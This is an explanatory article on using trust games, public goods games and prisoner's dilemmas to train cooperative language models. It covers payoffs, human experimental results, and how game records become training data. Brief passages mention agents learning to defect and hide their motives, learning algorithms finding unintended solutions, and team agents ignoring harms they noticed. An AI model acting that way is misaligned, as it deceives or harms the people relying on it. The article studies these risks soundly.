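# Trust games and shared-resource dilemmas as training data for cooperative AI

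## What are trust games and shared-resource dilemmas, and why train AI on them?

Trust games and shared-resource dilemmas are simple games that economists and psychologists use to study cooperation. Players make choices that earn them points or money, and the rules put each player's interests in conflict with the group's. Most of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all are selfish than if all cooperate. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives climate change as a real example. Any one country's emissions make little difference, so each country has a reason to leave the cuts to others. If they all do this, warming continues.

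AI researchers use these games to test how readily AI systems cooperate with each other or with people. They also train systems on records of play, hoping to make them better at cooperating. Most of the training experiments on language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) date from 2025 and 2026, and most use small or mid-sized models that anyone can download and modify.

### Four games and their payoffs

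The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest of the games. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (serve oneself at the other's expense). The payoffs below are from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
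| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 0 by defecting and loses 0.5 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two selfish players both defect and get 0, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

The payoffs in that table give a player two motives to defect, which Baumann calls greed and fear. Greed is the desire to get 1.5 instead of 1, and fear is the worry about ending up with −0.5. Other games contain only one of these motives. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A player never gains by abandoning a partner who stays, so the only reason to defect is fear that the partner won't. In Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face, the motive is greed. The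 difference matters for interpreting a model's choices, because reassurance about the partner might change the play of a model that defects out of fear but would only encourage one that defects out of greed.

A public goods game extends the problem to a group. For example, four players might each hold 20 units and decide how much to contribute to a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four players, including any who contributed nothing. Each unit contributed therefore returns 0.4 to every player. The contributor loses 0.6 on that unit, but the other three gain 1.2 between them, so the group gains 0.6 overall.

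A player who contributes *c* earns 20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the total contributed). If all four players contribute everything, each finishes with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps the original 20. A single free-rider among three full contributors finishes with 44, while the contributors get 24 each. With four players, the game is a dilemma only if the multiplier, here 0.4, is between 0.25 and 1. Below 0.25, contributing reduces the group's total, so nobody should do it. Above 1, contributing is profitable for the contributor, so individual and group interests don't conflict.

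With a common-pool resource, the players take from something that already exists, such as a fishery or a pasture. The stock regrows if the group limits its harvest and collapses if it does not. The incentive is close to that of the public goods game. Suppose a fish left in the water becomes two by next season, and five boats share the catch equally. The boat that left the fish gives up one fish now for 0.4 of a fish later, and the other four boats collect the remaining 1.6. However, the pool in a public goods game can start afresh every round, whereas damage to a fishery carries over into later rounds. Players who begin to limit their harvest after the stock has collapsed have nothing left to conserve. Baumann uses the older name for this outcome, the tragedy of the commons.

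The trust game differs in that the players move one after the other and only the first mover takes a risk. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) reported the original experiment. An investor holds 10 units and may send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much of the tripled sum to return, if any. Here the trustee starts with nothing, so a full transfer leaves the trustee holding 30 units. The temptation to keep the money is the same in the original, where, according to the online economics handbook EconPort, both players began with $10 and a full transfer left the trustee with $40.

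To see what selfish players do in a single round, start with the last move. The trustee holds 30 and gains nothing by returning any of it, so a selfish trustee keeps everything. An investor who foresees this sends nothing. The investor ends with 10 and the trustee with 0, though a full transfer and an even split would have given them 15 each. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, put the trustee's side flatly: in a one-shot interaction trustworthiness never pays in money. Berg and her co-authors chose a single anonymous round for that reason. As EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes the procedure, complete anonymity removed reputation as a motive, so that any money the investors sent had to reflect something else. (People did send money, and did return some of it.)

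The trust game is a social dilemma only in a loose sense, because keeping the money isn't always the investor's best choice. An investor with good reason to expect 15 back does better by sending the 10. But the tension is the same, and most researchers treat the games together.

### What repetition makes possible

In a repeated version of the game, the same two players continue after each round with probability *d*. The investor sends 10 every time and the trustee returns 15 of the 30, but after a single betrayal the investor never sends again.

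A trustee who keeps to the arrangement earns 15 in this round, 15 in the next with probability *d*, 15 in the one after that with probability *d*², and so on. The expected total is 15/(1 − *d*). A trustee who betrays the investor gets 30 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty is worth at least as much as betrayal when

15/(1 − *d*) ≥ 30, which means *d* ≥ 0.5.

At *d* = 0.5 the game lasts two rounds on average, so on these numbers, cooperation can be worthwhile even without a long relationship.

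The threshold depends on how much the trustee returns. If the trustee sends back *r* of the 30 each round, the same calculation gives *d* ≥ *r*/30. Returning 20 is worthwhile for the trustee only if the continuation probability is at least two thirds. The investor won't accept less than 10, because then it would be better not to send at all, and a return of 10 requires *d* of at least one third. If *d* is lower, two selfish players can't sustain any arrangement built on full transfers. The prisoner's dilemma in the table above also requires *d* of at least one third, because against a partner who never forgives, cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − *d*) and defecting is worth 1.5 once.

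Repeating a game gives players future payoffs to lose, which makes room for reciprocity, or answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. According to Dafoe and colleagues, it works because it opens cooperatively, punishes defection at once, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and is simple enough for the other player to figure out.

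Repetition can make cooperation stable, but it doesn't guarantee it. An investor who never sends and a trustee who would keep everything are also giving the best possible replies to each other, however large *d* is. Dafoe and colleagues add that players stuck in mutual defection lack the experience that shows cooperating players that cooperation pays, so they must imagine the better arrangement or find it by chance.

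A known last round can also undo cooperation. If both players know that round ten is the last, the trustee gains nothing by returning money in that round and keeps everything. The investor expects this and sends nothing in round ten, which leaves the trustee with no reason to return money in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. According to Dafoe and colleagues, this unravelling requires players to know the length of the game, know that the other knows it, and so on for about as many steps as there are rounds, which means that better reasoners may cooperate less.

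Under the harsh rule in the example, an investor who stops sending after one betrayal gives up a profit of 5 in every later round. If the "betrayal" was a mistake, both players lose a good arrangement for no reason. Baumann notes that forgiving versions of tit-for-tat can outperform the strict one because they stop a single defection from setting off a string of retaliation.

### Measuring a model and training it

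Researchers who only want to measure a model have it play and record how much it sends as investor, how much it returns as trustee, and whether it retaliates. This doesn't change the model. Such measurements are easy to make but sensitive to wording. Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, discusses a poll that spread on social media, in which each person presses one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everyone lives, and if not, only those who pressed red survive. When people put the poll to language models, the models often leaned towards blue in quick answers and more often moved to red when told to reason explicitly. Agarwal, who works at the AI laboratory Softmax, finds this pattern worrying but concedes that small changes of wording change the answers. The example is also hard to interpret because everyone lives if everyone presses red, so a model that picks red isn't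 clearly defecting.

The training data is usually a set of trajectories. Each trajectory is a full record of what every player saw, said, chose and earned in one game. A trainer can use trajectories to change the model in more than one way.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further by adjusting it until it tends to produce responses like the examples a trainer has picked. A model trained on many examples of trustees returning half will tend to return half itself. The quality of the result depends on the trainer's choice of examples, because the model learns to imitate foolish moves as well as wise ones.

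In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely, so the trainer doesn't need to supply example answers. Games suit this method because they already have scores, but the trainer must still decide whose score to reward. Rewarding a trustee with its own payoff in single-round games teaches it to keep all 30. Rewarding collective welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs, removes that incentive but doesn't favor any particular division of the money, since the total is 30 whatever the trustee returns.

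In self-play, the model plays against copies of itself. The trainer can run as many games as the available compute allows, and the model's partner improves at the same pace as the model. The drawback is that the model encounters only its own habits. Dafoe and colleagues report a related problem in self-driving cars. Vehicles that performed well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in small ways such as inching forward at a junction.

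### The case for training on games

The argument for training AI on these games starts from how developers build today's language models. According to Agarwal, developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on human ratings of its answers, and lately also on mathematics and coding problems that a computer can check. None of these stages includes another agent with interests of its own, except as a character in the text. Softmax, which has an alternative to promote, complains on its home page, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, that today's AIs train on "static, single-player problem sets". The phrase is too sweeping, but it is a roughly fair description of the usual method.

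There is some direct evidence that good behaviour an AI learns alone can fail when it works with other agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Agents in a team tended to stay within their own subtask, even when they came across a harm they would have fixed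 if working alone.

This result is striking, but it isn't enough to make a case for trust games. The teammates all shared one goal, so no agent had anything to gain at another's expense. A written safety specification and one agent with the authority to enforce it were the most reliable remedy, and that is an organisational change. The experiment shows that testing a model alone is a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. Srinivasan and colleagues did no further training, so it doesn't show what kind of training would help.

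Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, describes parts of the internet filling up with AI-run accounts that talk to one another. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes future agents that would negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. The games are relevant to such negotiations because two agents that represent different people have partly opposed interests but can both gain from a deal. Conitzer and Oesterheld, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, expect interactions between AI systems to become more common and the stakes to rise as AI controls more of the world.

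In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them then at DeepMind, had already made the general case that the field had worked hard on the intelligence of single agents and too little on social intelligence, the ability of groups to cooperate on the problems they face. The field's famous successes with several players, such as chess, go and two-player poker, were in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, so nobody can learn to cooperate by playing them. Dafoe and colleagues checked this impression against citation records, using keywords as a rough proxy, and found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics.

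Dafoe and colleagues called for training environments in which cooperation is crucial to success, hard enough to be worth learning, and measurable. Some had to involve mixed motives, because problems of trust and commitment don't arise between players who want the same thing. A repeated trust game fits that description fairly well. Their paper also led to a $15 million foundation for such research, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary from the AI governance centre GovAI. They acknowledged that agents can use cooperative skill to shut others out, and that learning to cooperate can be hard to separate from learning to coerce.

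Softmax has made this kind of training its whole programme. Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded the company in San Francisco, and it had about ten staff at launch, according to the news site Core Memory. Its central idea is "organic alignment", which Softmax's *Align to flourish* explains by comparison with the body. Liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but share the goal of keeping the organism healthy, and Softmax wants AI agents to learn to share goals in a similar way, with each other and eventually with people. It uses multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple, game-like worlds. Agents would first learn to align with each other in small groups. If that succeeds, each group would act as a single larger agent and learn to align with other groups, and the cycle would repeat at growing scale until the agents can join with humans.

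Softmax contrasts this with what it calls hierarchical alignment, in which an AI follows rules or a person's orders. It objects that obedience works only while the rules or the person in charge are right, and that a smarter subordinate will find them wrong more often. That worry is reasonable, but the biological half of the argument is weaker. Evolution keeps producing cooperation from the bottom up, but it cannot design anything from the top down, so its record doesn't show that the bottom-up route is better.

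Agarwal makes the most concrete case for this training. Models learned something about programming by reading code, but became much better at it once developers trained them on tasks where a computer could run the program and check the result. He thinks models have read about cooperation but haven't practiced it. He proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", which would train agents in environments where reputation, bargaining, public goods and the repair of trust have real consequences for them. He also warns that these agents might get better at defecting and hiding their motives, and that competition might speed this up.

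### The doubt that a game teaches only the game

The trustee in the worked example returns half the money without caring about the investor. At *d* = 0.9 it is honest in every round, so its trajectories look exactly like those of a trustee who wants to be fair. A model that had merely learned to answer "15" whenever a prompt mentions an investor and a tripled transfer would also produce the same trajectories. A trainer who sees only the records cannot tell which of these the model has become. The differences appear later, when the model can identify a round as the last one, or when it is working for a customer and nobody has mentioned a game.

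Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow cooperative intelligence, which solves a limited class of problems and fails when conditions change, from the general kind that humans developed over time. They also point to well-documented cases of learning algorithms finding solutions that nobody intended. The comparison with programming doesn't settle whether cooperation learned in games will carry over to ordinary dealings. A program that runs correctly in training will usually run correctly elsewhere, because the computer applies the same rules. But a trust game's instructions state the payoffs, while an agent arranging a delivery or sharing a computing budget has to notice for itself that someone is relying on it.

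Softmax claims on its home page that the skills an agent gains in its games, including cooperation and negotiation, "carry into the real world", but it gives no measurements to support this. Researchers can test the claim by training a model on one game and then observing it in another with different rules, partners and wording. A few groups have begun to do so.

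## How do people play these games?

Researchers who call a language model trusting or selfish are usually comparing it with people. Economists have run these games with paid volunteers since the 1970s, and people's behaviour in them is hard to summarise. Many people cooperate in single-round games, where a selfish player never would, yet many still defect in long games, where everyone would gain from cooperating.

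### Trust between strangers

Berg and colleagues ran a single anonymous round in which 30 of the 32 investors sent money and five sent the full $10. Investors sent $5.16 on average.

Trustees differed sharply in how much they returned. Of the 28 whose investors had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing. Another 12 returned more than the investor had sent (11, by the count in *Reciprocal Motives*, a later paper on the same game). Investors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent all $10 got back $10.20. Across all 32 pairs, investors lost about 50 cents on average. Later experiments had similar results. Ashraf et al. cite a survey by the economist Colin Camerer that puts the usual return to trust at around zero. Someone who saw the transfer purely as a risky investment would have little reason to make it.

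Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of how the earlier 32 pairs had played. Investors sent $5.36 on average, hardly more than before, but trustees returned $6.46, so investors now made an average profit of $1.10. The increase in what trustees returned was only weakly significant (p = 0.1), and *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, a replication, found weaker and mixed patterns. This evidence is too weak to conclude that reading about other people's play makes trustees more generous.

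People's willingness to send money at all is much better established. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Investors sent less when they played against a simulated partner and when the experimenter paid at random. The amount trustees returned varied with the multiplier, whether they were students and whether they played both roles. There is therefore no single human level of trust to compare a model with, and a fair comparison has to give the model the same rules and description of its partner that the people had.

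### Altruism, expected repayment and fear

An investor who sends $5 may expect to get more than $5 back, or may just like the idea of a stranger having $15 and would send the money even if nothing could come back. The amount sent doesn't show which motive the investor had.

Economists separate trust from altruism with a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide the money and the other has no say. In EconPort's simple version of the trust game, the first player can exit, which leaves both players with $10, or engage, which lets the second player choose between a split that benefits both and keeping all $40. In the dictator game, the second player has no choice, and engaging gives them the $40 and leaves the first player with nothing. Someone who exits the dictator game shows that they prefer $10 each to giving everything away. If the same person engages in the trust game, altruism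 can't be the reason, so they must be counting on the second player not to keep everything.

The comparison identifies only some of the people who trust the second player. A very generous person may well trust the second player too, but engages in both games regardless, so these choices can't show it.

Trustees need a separate test, because a trustee who returns $15 of $30 may be repaying a kindness or may just dislike ending up so much richer than the other player. Researchers can give someone the same $30 without any investor having taken a risk, and see how much they hand over. If trustees return more than that in the trust game, the extra is reciprocity. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, combined the trust game with two such comparison games, and objected that much earlier research had assumed that altruism and a dislike of inequality played no part.

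Fear of punishment is a third possible motive. In the trust game, it arises only when there is more than one round, because the investor can punish only by no longer sending money.

### Ten rounds with the same partner

In King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues' *Getting to Know You* (2005), 48 pairs played ten rounds of the trust game while scanners recorded their brain activity. The investor could send up to 20 units each round, and the players never learned who their partners were.

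The researchers wanted to know what makes a player raise or lower the amount from one round to the next. Their measure of reciprocity subtracts the partner's change from the player's change in response. Suppose a trustee cuts the share repaid from 50% to 40%, and the investor responds by raising the investment from 10 to 14 of the 20 units available. The investor's change is +0.2 (from 50% to 70%) and the trustee's was −0.1, so the investor's reciprocity is 0.3. Zero would be exact tit-for-tat, while a positive number means the investor was kinder than that and a negative number means harsher.

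Of the predictors the researchers compared, the investor's reciprocity best forecast how the trustee's repayment would change. Its correlation with that change was 0.56, against 0.26 for the change in investment alone and 0.10 for the size of the investment. Trustees apparently cared less about how much they received than about how it compared with their own recent conduct. Investors also reacted to the trustee's reciprocity, but more weakly. The researchers attributed this difference to the rules, which let an investor keep 20 units every round but leave a trustee with nothing unless the investor sends some.

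However, some of that 0.56 may be an artifact of the arithmetic, because the trustee's last repayment enters both the reciprocity measure and the change it is meant to predict. A trustee who happens to repay very little in one round will probably repay more in the next, whatever the investor does, and this alone produces a positive correlation.

*(Re)building Cooperation* notes that one failure to reciprocate can start a breakdown in trust that is hard to repair, even when both players would gain by repairing it. In *The Rupture and Repair of Cooperation in Borderline Personality Disorder*, King-Casas, Sharp and colleagues (2008) studied how trustees repair trust, focusing on rounds in which the investor had sent $5 or less out of $20. Some trustees responded by returning at least a third of the tripled sum, enough to cover what the investor had sent. The researchers call this coaxing, and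 it preceded larger investments for up to four rounds. When trustees kept most of the money, investments stayed low. Trustees chose for themselves whether to coax, so part of the difference could come from other differences between the pairs.

Trustees with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable relationships, coaxed about half as often as healthy trustees. Their investors were at first as trusting as other investors but sent less in the last five rounds, while investment between healthy players stayed high throughout.

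### When another round is likely

The best evidence on the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a review by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. They pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Nearly three-quarters of the participants came from their own experiments, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data. In the repeated games, participants knew the chance of another round but never which round would be the last. Each participant played many such games and changed partners between them.

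The table shows Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of the percentage of players who cooperate in the first round. The payoffs, once rescaled, are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma in the first section.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.895 | 62 | 69 | 81 |

Beginners hardly react to the chance of another round. With practice, people learn to defect when the game will probably end soon and to cooperate when it will probably go on. (The last column rests on fewer participants, because many of the experiments stopped before a fifteenth game.)

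The middle row is odd at first sight. With these payoffs, cooperation can sustain itself once the continuation probability *d* reaches one third, yet at *d* = 0.5 only half of the players cooperate even after fourteen games. The trouble is that the one-third threshold takes for granted a partner who cooperates until betrayed. Suppose a player thinks there is an even chance that the partner will always defect. Cooperating until betrayed then earns 1/(1 − *d*) with the good partner and −0.5 with the bad one. Always defecting earns 1.5 and 0. Cooperating is at least as good on average when

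1/(1 − *d*) − 0.5 ≥ 1.5, which means *d* ≥ 0.5.

At *d* = 0.5, the player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At *d* = 0.9, a 6% chance of a cooperative partner is enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

This stricter test predicts what people do better, though still only roughly. In the seventh game, 56% of players opened by cooperating in experiments that met the test, compared with 16% in those that did not. Cooperation was high only where the payoffs and the chance of the game continuing made cooperating very safe. Fear that the other player won't cooperate therefore prevents a good deal of cooperation. Experience can raise or lower that fear. Participants whose previous partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to do so themselves, even though their next partner was usually someone else.

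Most players follow one of three simple rules: always defect, play tit-for-tat, or play Grim, which means cooperating until the first defection and defecting from then on. In one experiment with *d* = 0.75, the estimated shares were 40% for tit-for-tat, 30% for always defecting and 21% for Grim. The share for always defecting rose to 64% when the gain from defecting and the loss from being betrayed were both twice as large. Hardly anyone cooperates unconditionally. These shares are estimates because, when both players cooperate throughout, researchers can't tell whether either would have punished a defection.

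Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that people cooperate in these games mainly for strategic reasons. They describe an experiment by Reuben and Suetens in which players could choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. Players defected more in the last round, and few cooperated then even when they learned that their partner had. People who give more in a dictator game also cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma, but only when another round is too unlikely to give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. When players know the number of rounds in advance, cooperation in the final round drops close to zero.

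How much of the past a player can see should also matter, especially to a player who follows Grim and insists on a clean record. If a well-meaning partner defects by accident in 5% of rounds, the last round will be clean 95% of the time, but the last ten will all be clean only about 60% of the time. The Grim player will therefore refuse to cooperate much more often when shown ten rounds than when shown one. Ma and colleagues reported in 2021 that a longer visible history can lower cooperation among people. But a long history helps players predict each other. In a separate run of the ten-round trust game with 21 pairs, King-Casas, Tomlin and their co-authors asked trustees to guess each investment, and the guesses became more accurate as the game went on.

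### Groups, fines and talk

In a two-player game, a player whose partner defects can respond by withholding cooperation from that partner, but in a public goods game, a player who stops contributing hurts the whole group, including those who contributed their share.

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. Even without free-riders, cooperation among them can collapse if each person gives slightly less than the others did. For example, if four players each contribute 10 units in the first round and then 80% of the others' average from the previous round, they give 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth.

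In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) asked participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, and also had them play a repeated game. Most people wanted to give somewhat less than the others gave. In simulations based on their answers, contributions declined mainly because of this preference, and much less because of growing pessimism about other people.

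Fines can stop the decline. In the first section's example, a free-rider alongside three contributors finished with 44 units. Suppose a player can spend one unit to take three from someone else. If the contributors spend five units between them, the free-rider drops to 29, which is less than the 32 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. But each contributor would rather leave the fining to the other two, so a selfish group would never fine anyone.

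In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let players pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players punished free-riders heavily, although they gained no money from it. Contributions rose, and in groups that stayed together they came close to the maximum. Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, also describe the fall in free riding as dramatic when people can punish each other. But a contribution made under the threat of a fine is weak evidence of generosity, so experimenters have to remove the threat to find out whether a player gives willingly.

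Talking seems to help groups manage a common-pool resource more than fines do. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, varied whether group members could talk, fine each other or do both. Talking helped even though nobody could enforce a promise. Fines without talk helped much less, because the cost of fining used up much of the gain. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best. Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, used a resource that regrew over time and across space, which is closer to a real fishery or pasture. People again paid to punish each other, but punishment did not increase the total harvest unless the group could also talk.

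### Human play as a model to copy

Anyone who wants an AI to play as people do must first decide which people it should imitate, because the average is a poor target. In Berg and colleagues' first experiment, trustees returned about 30% of what they received on average, but nearly all of them either kept almost everything or returned more than the third that repays the investor. At most five of the 28 trustees who received more than the minimum could have returned close to 30%. A model that always returned 30% would match this average but behave like almost none of the trustees.

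The choice of records also determines how experienced the imitated players are. A model trained on people's first games of the prisoner's dilemma would barely adjust its play to how long the relationship is likely to last. Training on their fifteenth games would produce a model that cooperates in long relationships and exploits its partners in short ones. That strategy is sensible for a person trying to earn money in a laboratory, but it is a bad one for an AI agent that deals with most people only once.

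Copying how people play can also reproduce their failures to cooperate. King-Casas, Sharp and their co-authors programmed a computer to play the trustee either as healthy people did or as people with borderline personality disorder did, and had 68 new investors play against it. When the computer used the second pattern of repayments, cooperation broke down as it had with the human trustees, so the repayments alone were enough to cause the breakdown.

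Human records are still useful for comparing a model's play with people's under the same rules, and researchers can use the dictator game to check whether a generous investor is acting out of trust. But training a model to imitate trustees in general won't make it a trustworthy trustee, since 12 of those 28 gave back a dollar or less.

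## How is play turned into training data?

The record of a finished game is a list of moves and payoffs. Before a language model can learn from it, someone has to write it out as text and decide which moves the model should copy, which it should avoid and which should earn a reward. The game's design matters just as much, because it limits what the record can contain.

### Setting up and running the games

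*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) uses FAIRGAME, a program that has language models play games against each other. The researcher writes a configuration file with the payoffs, possible moves, number of rounds, models and language. A separate template holds the instructions in ordinary prose. In each round, the program fills in the template with the payoffs and the history so far, sends it to each model, reads a move from the reply, calculates each model's payoff and adds the result to the history, which is the trajectory once the game ends.

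The payoffs determine how much a player loses by cooperating. One of the games was a three-player public goods game in which each player contributed either 10 units or nothing, and the multiplier was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. A player loses 6.3 units by contributing at the lowest multiplier and only 0.3 at the highest. The models contributed more as the multiplier rose, but records of players giving up 0.3 units are poor data for teaching a model to make sacrifices.

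How a game ends also affects the training data. Huynh and colleagues told the models that the game would last ten rounds, and cooperation collapsed in the final ones, so a model that imitated these logs would learn to defect near the end. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) included a trust game in which a die roll after each round could stop play early, although no game went past six rounds.

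The history a player sees becomes part of the model's prompt. If it covers only the last round, the model can learn to respond to a defection but can't learn to spot a partner who defects every fifth round. Letting players talk adds promises to the record. A log of amounts alone wouldn't show that a trustee who kept everything had broken a promise to return half.

Shortcuts in running the games can spoil the data. Ou and colleagues typed their requests into the public chat pages of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, and had each chatbot play 30 single-round games against itself per request. The games weren't independent, because a chatbot's earlier answers are part of the input for its later ones.

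### Four sources of choices

Records of human choices are the obvious place to start. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text for language models, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 70B on it to produce Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do. For people whose data was not used in training, the typical probability the model gave to their actual choices was about 64%, up from 56% before fine-tuning.

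Psych-101 contains hardly any data on cooperation. The results table covers 40 kinds of task, mostly gambling, memory and learning, and none is a trust game, a public goods game or a prisoner's dilemma. Binz and colleagues listed economic games among the things to add. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the project, warns that hidden regularities in the dataset may explain part of Centaur's success.

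Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced a larger successor, Psych-201, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. It has 25.9 million responses, but only seven of the roughly 111 added studies are labelled "economic games". These include repeated two-player games and a public goods game, but no study in the list is labelled a trust game. Anyone who wants to train a model on human trust games will mostly have to collect the data from the original experiments. Such records can teach a model how people respond to kindness and betrayal, but they seldom include people's reasons for their choices.

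A trainer can also compute the choices from a formula for what a player should value. This gives as many consistent examples as needed, but the formula may imply choices its designer didn't intend. Suppose a player values its own payoff plus half of its partner's. As investor it sends everything, because each unit sent costs it 1 and gives the partner 3, which it values at 1.5. As trustee it returns nothing, because each unit returned costs it 1 and gives the partner 1, which it values at only 0.5. A model trained on these choices would invest generously but never repay anyone who trusted it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes a related method, which fine-tunes models to follow formal rules for updating beliefs.

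A stronger model can generate transcripts of whole games, including the reasoning and messages that human logs often lack. A model trained on these transcripts may also pick up the stronger model's bad habits, and the transcripts won't contain good moves that the stronger model never makes.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates new data by playing. It can find strategies that nobody demonstrated, and the data include its partner's response to each move. But the model can't learn the value of a move it never tries, and what it learns depends heavily on the reward and its partners.

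### One game, three kinds of training data

Suppose an investor receives 10 units in each of three rounds, and the trustee starts each round with nothing.

| Round | Investor sends | Trustee receives | Trustee returns | Investor earns | Trustee earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 45 | 10 | 25 | 35 |

The investor would have had 30 by never sending anything.

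For supervised fine-tuning, each move becomes one example. The prompt contains the rules and the history up to that point, and the move is the response that the model should learn to give. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are the histories before the trustee's three moves, training on the trustee minimises

−[log *p*(7 | *h*₁) + log *p*(0 | *h*₂) + log *p*(3 | *h*₃)],

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the move.

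The middle term trains the model to betray trust. The trustee repaid the first transfer, the investor responded by sending more, and the trustee kept all 24. Together, the three examples are even worse, because the trustee behaves like a swindler, repaying about half of the small sums and nothing of the large one.

Training on the investor's moves gives a very different model. The investor reciprocates, sending more after a good return (from 5 to 8) and much less after a bad one (from 8 to 2). The text of the game is the same in both cases, and only the moves used for training differ. Binz and colleagues made this kind of choice in *Centaur*, where they trained only on the participants' responses and not on the instructions. In a two-player game, the trainer also has to leave out one player's moves, or the model will learn both parts.

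A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one of which the model is trained to favour. The log contains only one response for round 2, returning 0, so the trainer has to invent the alternative. Returning 11 would have left each player with 13 for the round and collective welfare unchanged at 26. A trainer who cares about equality would mark 11 as the better answer, while one who cares about the trustee's earnings in that round would mark 0.

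If the investor had sent 8 again in round 3 instead of 2, the two players would have earned 12 more between them. But that never happened, so a trainer who prefers 11 for this reason is guessing how the investor would have reacted.

Reinforcement learning requires a score for the log. If the score is the trustee's own earnings, the betrayal earns 24 immediately and 3 in the next round, for a total of 27. Returning 11 would have left the trustee with 13, so it would have needed more than 14 in round 3 to do better. With an even split, it would have received that much only if the investor had sent all 10. Whether betrayal earns more therefore depends on the investor, and the model can learn this only by playing many more games.

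Rewarding the investor with its own earnings works against imitation training. The investor earned 25 by reciprocating and would have earned 30 by sending nothing. Against this trustee, the reward therefore favours never trusting anyone, even though the investor's moves are the ones most worth imitating.

### Checking the game and the labels

A program can check whether a payoff table is a prisoner's dilemma, but checking a story about two firms or two neighbours is much harder. Stories, though, are closer to the situations in which people will use these models.

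Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, tried to produce many such stories. They found numerical payoffs awkward, so they asked their writers to explain in words why each story met the definition of the dilemma and why the gain from defecting came at the other side's expense. They still rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas that paid writers produced, and many of the rejected stories were really Chicken or Stag Hunt.

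Chan and colleagues also had a GPT-3 model write 1,200 scenarios, 400 of them meant to be prisoner's dilemmas, and paid three contractors to check each one. The contractors accepted 136 of the 400. The final dataset has 786 scenarios of all kinds. Chan and colleagues then checked a sample of 20 scenarios from each kind of game and found a false-positive rate of 0.85 for the prisoner's dilemma, compared with about 0.3 for the simpler games. If the 0.85 held for all 136 accepted dilemmas, only about 20 would be genuine, though the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely.

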